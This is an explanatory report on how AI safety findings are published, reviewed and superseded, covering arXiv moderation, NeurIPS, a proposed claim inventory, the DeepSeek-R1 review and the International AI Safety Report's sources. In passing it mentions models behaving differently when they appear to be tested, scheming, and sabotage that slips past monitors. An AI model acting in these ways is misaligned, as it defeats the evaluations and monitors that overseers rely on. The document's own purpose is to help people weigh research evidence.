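# Peer review, preprints and outdated findings in AI safety research: what applied systems can rely on

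## How AI safety findings are published and how they lose their standing

AI safety research examines how AI systems cause harm or depart from what their makers intended, and how to prevent this. Its findings include the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, a training method that lowers that rate, and a demonstration that a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test. Companies, test institutes and governments cite such findings when deciding what to build, test for and permit.

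Much AI safety research is published before any independent expert has assessed it, and much of it describes models that their makers have since replaced. People who rely on this research disagree about how to handle these problems. Some would accept only work that has passed peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper for a journal or conference, which then accepts or rejects it. Others would judge unreviewed work on its merits. A third group would date every claim and recheck it later, regardless of who reviewed it. The best approach depends partly on who looks at a finding before it is published and what can happen to it afterwards.

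### Routes to publication

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. The three most important conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) requires anonymous submissions of at most nine pages plus appendices, along with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency and ethics. It encourages authors to upload their code, but reviewers work mainly from the text and do not usually rerun experiments. Authors submit in spring, hear the decision in early autumn and present in December. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main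 track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Authors revise an accepted paper once more for the final version, after which the text is largely fixed. However, the organisers can investigate a breach of their code of ethics at any time and revoke a paper's publication status.

Journals are slower. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, put journal review at six months to two years, because a paper may go through several rounds. Machine learning journals accept papers all year round, and some of those papers are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal articles for presentation at this December's conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A journal can publish a correction to an article, or a retraction, which is the publisher's formal notice that readers should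 no longer rely on the article.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, a server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991 and that now holds more than three million papers. arXiv normally closes each batch of submissions at 14:00 Eastern time and announces it at 20:00 the same day (Boboris, 2026, *Attention Authors*). The NeurIPS conference supplies a version of its paper template for authors who want to post a preprint under their own names, so a single finding may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, with differences between them.

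Authors can change an arXiv preprint only by adding a new numbered version. Each public version is permanent, as arXiv explains in *Submission Version Availability*, so the old text stays readable. A careful citation therefore includes the version number. Without it, the link leads to the newest version, which may no longer contain the sentence that somebody relied on. The same practice applies to a living review, a summary of research whose authors search the literature again and update it on a schedule. On arXiv, each update keeps the original identifier, so the date in the identifier may be several years older than the text.

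Withdrawal marks a preprint as one that its authors no longer put forward. On arXiv, it creates a new version that gives the reason and has no full text (*Withdrawing an article*). Earlier versions can still be downloaded, under a banner that points to the withdrawal. bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, marks withdrawals more conspicuously by watermarking the earlier files and putting "Withdrawn:" before the title (*Preprint withdrawals*, 2023). Withdrawal is uncommon. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, well under one per cent of the archive.

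Developers of large models publish a good deal of safety evidence themselves. Suh and colleagues name Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have released major results as preprints without waiting for a journal. System cards are even less like journal articles. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, published with the model. The developer's staff run most of the tests and write up the results, sometimes with contributions from outside testers invited by the company, and the product's launch date determines the timetable. The company can revise the document later and chooses whether to keep a visible record of the changes.

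Forum posts are the quickest way to publish a finding. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, carry everything from half-formed ideas to complete experiments with code and data. Most checking happens after publication, in readers' comments, and ranges from detailed expert review to none. Authors can edit their posts at any time.

### What arXiv moderators check

Much AI research appears first on arXiv, but a paper's presence there doesn't mean that its findings have been endorsed. arXiv screens submissions with the help of hundreds of specialist volunteer moderators. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, they check whether a paper is in the right subject category and is likely to interest professional researchers. If the paper seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up. On a typical day, a moderator may check ten papers in about ten minutes.

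arXiv can turn a paper down for plagiarism, fabricated content, careless preparation or a lack of original research. But in a minute per paper nobody can establish whether the statistics are sound or whether the code does what the text describes. Moderators "are not referees", in arXiv's own words, and they give authors no feedback. A wrong result in a competent-looking paper will usually pass.

Rising submissions are now straining even this light screening. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, then a record, and that those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). Much of the increase comes from AI tools,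 which make papers faster to write. arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions.

The first change concerned surveys, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider such papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them, which reverses the usual order. The section had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and arXiv presented the change as firmer enforcement of an old rule, the technology news site 404 Media reported. Surveys and position papers are common in AI safety, and new ones that no reviewed venue has accepted now have to appear elsewhere, such as on a forum or an organisation's own website.

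In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one; until then an academic email address had been enough. In May, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they did not check text from a language model. Examples are references to papers that do not exist, or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. If a paper contains such evidence, Dietterich wrote in a statement reproduced by 404 Media, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Maruccia (2026) reported for TechSpot that moderators must first verify the evidence and that authors can appeal.

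Accounts differ slightly on what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich wrote that banned authors must then have each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in a number of cases, depending on the offence, and typically lifts after three such papers. Either way, the rule punishes carelessness, because an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references leaves no evidence of this kind, however weak the research.

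Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each author to submit only two papers per calendar month. An older limit, in force since 2024 according to The Insider, allows each author at most three papers under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the monthly cap, and a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. It is meant to protect moderators' time, because a small share of authors had been submitting many poor papers. Dietterich said in a statement that good papers could wait "for days or weeks as a result" (quoted in Gault, 2026).

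In the cap's first month, October, submissions reached another record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Data & Society, a research institute, reported that rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023 and that the surge came primarily from first-time submitters. One month is little evidence, but the October figure is consistent with that report, since a limit per author does little to reduce submissions when the number of authors is growing.

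### How many safety papers there are

The best count of reviewed AI safety papers covers the 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count is 999 so far, or 8.3% of accepted papers, and excludes NeurIPS, which opens on 6 December.

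These figures depend on what counts as safety research. The classifier put fairness, truthfulness and explainability into separate classes. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used a wider definition and covered a much wider range of publications. It counted about 30,000 safety-related articles for 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of AI research, compared with the conference count of 114 for 2019 to 2022.

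A conference count also leaves out much of what people in the field read and cite: rejected papers, papers never submitted to a conference, preprints, company reports and forum posts. It omits papers from workshops too, the smaller specialist meetings attached to a conference. NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops for 2026. Of the 2,328 papers counted, 657 are on interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal workings. Only 9 are on AI control, which asks how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, and 5 are on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. These low counts probably reflect where researchers in the two areas publish more than how much work they do. Someone who cites only main-conference papers will therefore find very little on either topic, despite finding plenty on interpretability.

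### Five ways a finding loses its standing

A finding can stop being a good basis for a decision in several ways, and they call for different responses. The examples below are invented.

| What happens to the finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or retracted | The authors or the server withdraw a preprint, or a publisher retracts a paper. | The authors of a preprint on a harmful-content filter discover that its training data included their test questions, and withdraw the paper. |
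| Refuted | Later work shows that the conclusion was wrong from the start. | A second team finds a scoring error behind a model's supposed lies; with the error fixed, the lies disappear. |
| Not replicated | Researchers repeat the study and do not get the result. | Two laboratories rerun a training method that had halved dangerous answers and see no improvement. |
| Narrowed in scope | The result holds, but under fewer conditions than its authors first stated. | A monitor that catches sabotage in short programming tasks misses it in long ones. |
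| Overtaken by newer models | The result was right for the models in the study, but current models behave differently. | A trick that worked on a chatbot in 60% of attempts in 2024 works on its 2026 successor in 2%. |

Only the first of these is a formal act, and it does not reliably indicate error. When authors merge two short preprints into a longer one, arXiv has them withdraw the leftover paper with a note pointing to the merged version, even if both papers are sound. NeurIPS can revoke a paper over an ethics violation even if its numbers are correct. Conversely, a refuted paper may stay online for years without any notice because neither its authors nor its publisher has acted.

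Failed replications are easily confused with refutations. In a replication, the same or other researchers repeat a study to see whether the result holds. If it fails, the original result may have been a fluke, but the repeat may also have used a different prompt or model, or too few trials. A refutation identifies what went wrong. Until somebody does that, a failed replication is a reason to lower confidence in the original result, by an amount that depends on how closely the repeat followed the original study.

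Overtaking is different because it leaves the original result true. Suppose researchers tested one model snapshot, meaning one fixed, dated version of a model, and found that a certain trick worked on it in 60 of 100 attempts. Readers often generalize from such a result without noticing, and conclude that the trick works on chatbots. That conclusion assumes that the models now in use resemble the one tested. Later releases can make this assumption false, though they can't change the original result. The assumption is easy to miss because a company can put a new model behind an old product name. In this report, claim currency means how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and products it concerns have changed.

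The old measurement still has some uses. It applies in full to anyone who still runs that snapshot, which is common with models whose weights are free to download, and it gives a baseline for measuring the successor, which may be worse. A finding is superseded when later work or newer models have replaced it as the best basis for a claim. The term does not imply that the people who produced the finding made a mistake.

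### Applied systems

All this matters most when an applied system depends on the finding. An applied system is anything in use whose design or approval rests on cited research, such as a product, safeguard, test procedure or policy. A company's filter for dangerous requests is an applied system if its designers chose the method because a preprint reported that it blocked most attacks. A government framework can also be one. Suh and colleagues note that the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cites preprints.

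Approval often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a cited finding no longer holds, the part of the argument that depends on it loses its support, but the system keeps running unchanged. Some organisations therefore set review triggers in advance. These are events or dates, such as a change of model, that require someone to recheck a cited claim.

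An assistant that answers questions from a store of papers is also an applied system. Its store may include the first version of a preprint that its authors withdrew a year later, and the person asking the question may never see the withdrawal notice on arXiv.

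## The case for relying on peer-reviewed work

Someone who approves a chatbot or a safety filter can rarely rerun the research behind it. They see the finished paper, and the authors don't have to reply if they ask for the test questions or the failed runs. A reviewer has more leverage, because authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to answer questions and supply what is missing. Supporters of peer review want decisions about AI to rest on work that has been questioned this way.

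Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed a paper on a major language model in 2025. He said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that unless developers share much of their process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". Four computer scientists at the University of Oxford make the argument in more detail. They think that safety claims need peer review and that NeurIPS should hold such claims to a higher standard than it does now.

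### Why the weightiest claims are the hardest to check

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that "the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible". They call this an evidential inversion because, in most of machine learning, researchers face more pressure to share code and data when a claim is more important. Papers on image recognition usually come with code, a trained model and a fixed test set, even though little may depend on the result. A safety score, however, often appears as a single summary figure, and reports from red teams, the testers who try to make a model do harm, tend to be written in prose with no protocol. Governments may rely on a developer's conclusion that a model poses little risk to society, even though outsiders can trace almost none of the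 method behind it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because the answers were in its training data. They regard Anthropic's disclosure for the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative yet. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety results.

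The inversion is their own classification, based largely on indexes of company transparency. They did not count how many papers of each kind other researchers had managed to rerun, so the size of the gap is unknown. A claim that nobody can reproduce may still be true, but if it contains an error, nobody outside the company is likely to find it.

### Frontier safety claims and the claim inventory

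Their remedy applies to frontier AI safety claims, which are published assertions about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about how well its makers have limited its risks to society. To qualify, an assertion must be likely to influence public governance, standards or purchasing, whatever its authors intended.

A model falls within the definition if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Smaller models qualify if the paper reports any test, whatever the result, of certain dangerous abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattack, self-replication or strategic deception. The definition excludes plain measurements, such as benchmark scores, unless the abstract, the conclusion or the policy discussion uses them to argue that a model is fit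 for release, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

Authors who make such claims would have to submit a claim inventory that lists each claim with its scope, the materials needed to check it, the main uncertainties and the level of disclosure requested. The scope statement would identify the version tested, such as the one released for sale or one with its refusals deliberately weakened. It would also record whether the test was run offline or in live use, and which surrounding safeguards were switched on. An operator could compare those details with the system it runs, which few papers now make easy.

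Each claim would then go into one of three tiers. The first is the default, and reviewers could challenge the authors' choice.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors supply | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Publication would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risk. | Test prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute for it, the model version and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
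| 2: controlled | Publication would be risky, but a confidential review is possible. | Full materials for a confidential panel or approved auditors; for the public, a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| 3: restricted | Even a confidential review is not feasible. | The claim, and an explanation of why neither of the other tiers is possible | Context only; it cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold |

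### One claim in each tier

A developer might claim that an external red team found no dangerous uplift above the threshold. Uplift is the extra help that a model gives to somebody trying to do harm, in this case with weapons of mass destruction. To assess the claim, a reader needs to know the red team's protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and what the tests covered. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

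In tier 1, researchers would publish everything, another laboratory could repeat the test, and the claim would be as credible as any other experimental result. But a good set of questions about building weapons is itself dangerous. Researchers could publish harmless substitute questions instead, but results on those would be weaker evidence about real weapons work.

In tier 2, a panel of five to seven people would examine the full materials in a secure setting and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts and the panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. First, the AI model that scored the answers disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, a rate that would put about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts in dispute. Second, the developer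 tested the model without the software that lets it act as an agent, so the result doesn't cover that use. Third, nobody checked whether the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. A company that plans to let the same model work unattended with tools would need further evidence.

In tier 3, the paper could report that a red team had examined the model and explain why the material must stay secret, but it could not conclude that the model is below the threshold. Someone writing a safety case could mention the exercise as background but would need other evidence to support the argument. The same would apply to a sentence in a system card that reports a reassuring red-team result without giving any way to check it.

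### What reviewers changed in the DeepSeek-R1 paper

The best-known peer review of a large language model is that of DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download in January 2025, along with a preprint. Nature published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September, with a file of the reviewers' comments. Scientific American, in an article reprinted from Nature, reported that R1 was probably the first major large language model to be peer reviewed. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the reporter that review helps to verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other firms should follow.

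After the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about the model's training data and safety. Some of that language remains in the published paper, which still presents an "aha moment" in which the model appears to catch its own mistake.

The safety details are more useful. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares R1 with rival models on six public safety tests. Some of the scores date from April 2025, so this comparison cannot have been in the January preprint. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 with its written reasoning hidden scored 96.3% for safety when DeepSeek's own filter was running and 58.0% without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.7%. The filter looks for risky keywords and then has a second model review the conversation. People who download R1 and run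 it themselves don't get this filter, so 58.0% is the relevant figure for them unless they build a similar one, as the supplement advises.

Peer review settled less about the training data. Press reports in January had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's systems, so the model may have gained some knowledge from them indirectly. It also concedes that its method for removing test questions from the training data misses paraphrases, which may have inflated scores on benchmarks released before 2024. DeepSeek has not published the data. Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 had not copied OpenAI's models, but was more confident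 partly because other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, made outside peer review, suggested that DeepSeek would not have needed to.

R1 shows what reviewers can obtain from a willing company, but they did not replace the company's testing, since DeepSeek produced the HarmBench scores itself. One paper is also weak evidence of how reliably reviewers find errors, but there are larger studies of this.

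### A journal for alignment research

Much alignment research, which is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no natural place to go for review. A new publication, the Alignment Journal, is meant to provide one. In *An Alignment Journal*, published in April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out plans for the journal and describe the checking of work on preprint servers and forums as "extremely uneven and illegible". Deep expert review often goes only to the most popular work, and an outsider cannot easily tell which posts have had it. Universities give experts little credit for informal reviewing, so experts have little incentive to do more. The organisers also consider existing journals slow and often unfamiliar with the field, and conference reviewers rushed and poorly motivated.

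The Alignment Journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers, and it expects to spend roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for excellent work, with $100 more for each week saved on a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The organisers tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, at a cost of about $850 per paper. First reports came in promptly, but the conference deadline may explain that just as well as the payments do. Replies after the conference were slow.

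Authors will not know who is reviewing their paper during review, but if the journal accepts it, the reviewers' names become public by default. One reviewer also writes a second abstract, which appears beside the authors' own and describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors don't have to agree with it, but if they can't get it changed, their only option is to withdraw the paper. The second abstract should also warn readers when the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. For someone deciding whether to rely on a paper, the second abstract could be more useful than knowing only that the paper was accepted.

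The Alignment Journal's scope limits its usefulness for applied systems. It covers claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. The journal also considers experiments that test such claims, rigorous studies of misbehaviour in leading models, and refutations of published results. It will usually decline, without review, benchmark papers, tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies that do not advance theory, and work on attacks and defences that does not engage with theory. Someone choosing a filter is most likely to cite papers of these kinds. A paper must also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, so a rejected paper may still be sound.

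The journal was not yet publishing when it announced its editors, shortly before October 2026. It was inviting submissions of selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone during October.

### Delay, scarce reviewers and secret evidence

The most common objection is that review comes too late. Nearly eight months passed between the R1 preprint and the Nature paper, and by then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. Sun thought almost all research that year on training language models by trial and error might have drawn on R1 in some way. Anyone who waited for the reviewed safety figures would have waited through most of the period when others were adopting the model.

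Supporters of peer review reply that it doesn't have to delay publication. The Alignment Journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint, with rare exceptions, and it offers bonuses for speed. The claim inventory would take authors several hours at most. These measures shorten the wait for review but don't eliminate it. A reviewed paper can inform a decision to keep, change or drop a system, but the first decision to use a new model will often have to rely on unreviewed evidence.

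Qualified reviewers are also hard to find. In a survey cited by the Alignment Journal, 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. The journal plans to let researchers nominate themselves and to use language models to search for candidates. AI can also write reviews. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review in under 24 hours, for less than a dollar per paper. These reviews did not include scores or recommendations.

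Money and software do little to make reviewers more independent. Many of the people who understand tests of frontier models work for the companies that build them, or recently did. The rules that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for their panel would exclude academics who had received funding from a leading AI company in the past two years, and anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five. Both rules are reasonable, but they shrink an already small pool. Payment also doesn't help recruit some of the best-qualified outsiders, because most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute aren't allowed to accept it.

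In principle, the second tier answers the objection that some evidence is too dangerous to publish, because a panel could review that evidence confidentially. Medical ethics boards already examine private patient data, and security teams examine software flaws before the public hears of them. But NeurIPS has no such panel. The proposed pilot would begin only in the scheme's second year and would take at most five papers a year, each requiring 40 to 60 hours of panel time. Leaks and undue company influence would remain possible despite access logs and fixed terms. Until a panel exists, a dangerous-capability claim with secret evidence cannot enter the second tier at NeurIPS.

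Companies could also avoid the arrangement by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work a standing that their own reports lack, and that a refusal to show evidence even in confidence is informative. This argument is persuasive for papers that companies want to present at a conference, but it does not apply to system cards, where companies make many of the claims that justify a release. Someone who accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would have to set system cards aside, even when they contain the only published tests of a model.

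## The case for judging unreviewed work on its merits

A person can value peer review and still rely on unreviewed work. A competent reader can often judge a preprint or forum post directly, by looking at what the authors did, how fully they describe it and what other researchers have said about it. On this view, conference acceptance is useful information about a paper, but the lack of it is no reason to ignore the paper, especially when nobody has published reviewed work on the same question.

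### Speed and access to current models

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, argues for speed in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how safety research moved away from universities. Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, adds that most people have already seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference.

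Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years might feel there is no time for "standing around writing". This explains why authors skip review but gives no reason to believe their results, since people in a hurry make more mistakes. Users have a better reason to want speed, since they would have had to wait nearly eight months for the reviewed DeepSeek-R1 paper.

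*Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, is by a journal editor who has seen studies of new technology become outdated during review. The editor nevertheless argues that if a software update can make a manuscript obsolete, the manuscript lacked lasting analysis and did not belong in a journal anyway. The Alignment Journal has a similar rule. This may suit journals, but people who operate AI systems still need to know which attacks work on the model they have just installed, and they will have to get that information from preprints, posts and company reports.

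The other practical argument is access. The companies that build the leading models keep them closed, so outsiders usually can't examine a model before its release or study how it was trained. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the newest models. Not everyone inside a company has the same access, though, and some employees report having little more than academics. A company's name on a paper is weak evidence that the paper's authors had special access, so a reader should check which model they tested and how much access they had to it.

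Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers, mostly to judge how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from a single company. If they are accurate, a paper can be sound and still give a misleading picture because less flattering results went unpublished. Close reading can't reveal those results, and neither can peer review, since reviewers see only what authors submit.

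### Who actually reads a preprint

Supporters of preprints argue that open publication lets a whole field look for errors, rather than the few reviewers a conference would ask. In 2023, for example, a group of physicists posted a preprint claiming to have made a room-temperature superconductor. Other laboratories tried to reproduce it, and within a couple of weeks new preprints had apparently debunked the claim. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed discussions that traditional venues rarely provide.

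According to *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, the vast majority of preprints probably receive no meaningful vetting. This is an informed guess rather than a count, but it is consistent with the Alignment Journal's complaint that deep review often goes only to the most popular work.

A lack of criticism is therefore not a sign of approval. Someone who wants to rely on open criticism should look for evidence that it took place, such as detailed objections from people who know the subject, replies from the authors, a revised version, or a report from someone who reran the experiment.

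Readers may also judge the author instead of the work. Unlike an anonymous conference submission, a preprint shows its authors' names, and *Preprinting in AI Ethics* argues that this favours people who are already well known. It retells a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1886. Somebody left his name off, and the association rejected the paper, but accepted it at once after learning who had written it.

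### The argument about publishing on LessWrong

Krueger wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that he had urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues. Transformer quotes the three reasons they gave him for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise. He suggested that funders could make grants conditional on publishing in a form that outsiders can follow. He also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing protects researchers from more skilled competitors who might criticize their work.

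Some of the people who answered him defended the forums. One thought that preparing conference papers could cut some people's research output by half or more. This contributor had worked on neuroscience for two years without publishing a reviewed paper in the field, and believed that blog posts and direct contact had reached more neuroscientists than papers would have. The contributor had also sometimes discussed a published paper with its author and learned that hardly anyone else had read it in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees.

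Others argued that the experts best placed to find errors never see unreviewed work, or see it and move on. One contributor had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found the argument too loosely connected to code and mathematics to tell whether it was wrong. Another participant, who writes for both journals and forums, warned that work that feels like progress to its authors might quickly fail review because it repeats research they don't know about. Transformer reports a similar complaint from language-processing researchers, who say newcomers to interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods.

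Both sides argue from personal experience, and they may be less divided than the debate suggests. A reader commented under Transformer's article that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences. Several people in the LessWrong discussion recommended a compromise of writing a proper paper, posting it on arXiv and deciding later whether to submit it for review. This reaches more outside readers with little extra work, though arXiv's newer restrictions have since made it harder for some authors.

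A user mainly needs to know whether anyone outside the authors' own circle has examined the work. Transformer describes a small community whose members often share funders, offices and friends. It quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. One careful reading by a sceptic may therefore be stronger evidence than twenty approving comments from close colleagues.

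### How the International AI Safety Report chooses sources

The International AI Safety Report is a prominent attempt to use unreviewed research carefully. Governments agreed to support it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared the following May. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. The team issued a *First Key Update* in October 2025 and a *Second Key Update* in November, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026.

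The interim report states that not all its sources are peer-reviewed, because the field is developing so fast. Its writers commit to citing only high-quality sources and give six criteria for quality. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how a reader could apply each one.

| Criterion in the interim report | What a reader needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| The work is an original contribution that advances the field. | Knowledge of earlier research |
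| It engages comprehensively with existing literature, refers to others' work where appropriate and interprets it accurately. | Knowledge of earlier research |
| It discusses possible objections in good faith. | The paper, and some idea of what the objections are |
| It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically. | The paper |
| It clearly highlights the limitations of its methods. | The paper |
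| It has been influential in the scientific community. | Citations and other signs of use, which take time to build up |

A careful reader without specialist training can make a fair attempt at applying the third, fourth and fifth criteria, but the first two require an expert. None of the six requires shared code or data, or that anyone has repeated the experiment. The interim report does not explain how many criteria a source must meet. The January 2025 edition repeats the list but calls the items "indicators", which suggests a looser standard. The introduction to the 2026 edition omits the list.

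Influence is the least satisfactory criterion. A preprint that warns of a new danger has had no time to become influential, and papers can attract attention for reasons other than accuracy. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* gives the example of a 2023 preprint by Microsoft researchers that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4. The preprint had 1,183 citations by January 2024, and the interim report also cites it.

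The Report itself goes through extensive review. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. They reviewed the Report's text and did not necessarily rerun the studies it cites. A policymaker who finds a preprint in the Report learns that well-informed people thought it worth citing. That gives more assurance than arXiv's screening, but less than a review of the preprint itself.

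### The first 100 references and the asterisk

The reference list of the 2026 edition shows how much a report of this kind depends on unreviewed work. The table sorts the list's first 100 entries by the form in which the Report cites them and counts those marked with an asterisk, which the Report uses for "industry-affiliated references".

| Type of source | Number | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
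| Peer-reviewed publications | 23 | 0 |
| Preprints | 54 | 28 |
| Company documents, such as system cards and product pages | 17 | 17 |
| Publications by institutes or governments | 4 | 0 |
| Textbook | 1 | 0 |
| News article | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** |

These entries mostly support the opening chapter, which explains what general-purpose AI is and lists many products along with their makers' documents. Chapters on particular risks may cite a different mix of sources. Some of the company documents would also do badly on the interim report's criteria, but this matters little when, for example, a product page is cited only to show that the product exists. The same page would be poor evidence that the product is safe.

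The table probably understates how much of the work has passed review, because the Report sometimes cites a preprint when a reviewed version exists. The 2025 edition lists a well-known image recognition paper as published at ICLR 2021, but the 2026 edition lists it as a 2020 preprint. An audit of dataset licences appears twice in the 2026 list, once as a preprint and once, just outside the first 100, as an article in Nature Machine Intelligence. Readers should therefore search for a reviewed version of a listed preprint before calling the work unreviewed.

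An asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. It alerts readers that the authors' employer may have a stake in the result, but it doesn't show whether the result is correct or has been reviewed. In this sample, 26 of the 54 preprints have no asterisk, including a study by the non-profit METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. Readers could still easily take the asterisk to mean "unreviewed", because every entry that has one is a preprint or a company document.

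A missing asterisk doesn't guarantee independence either. Three reviewed papers in the sample lack one although company researchers wrote most or all of them: Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models; OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback; and the paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of molecules. All three appear to qualify for an asterisk under the Report's own definition. The image recognition paper has an asterisk in the 2026 edition, where it is listed as a preprint, but not in the 2025 edition, where it is listed as a conference paper. The definition also leaves out papers where company staff are a minority of the authors, and research that a company paid for but did not write.

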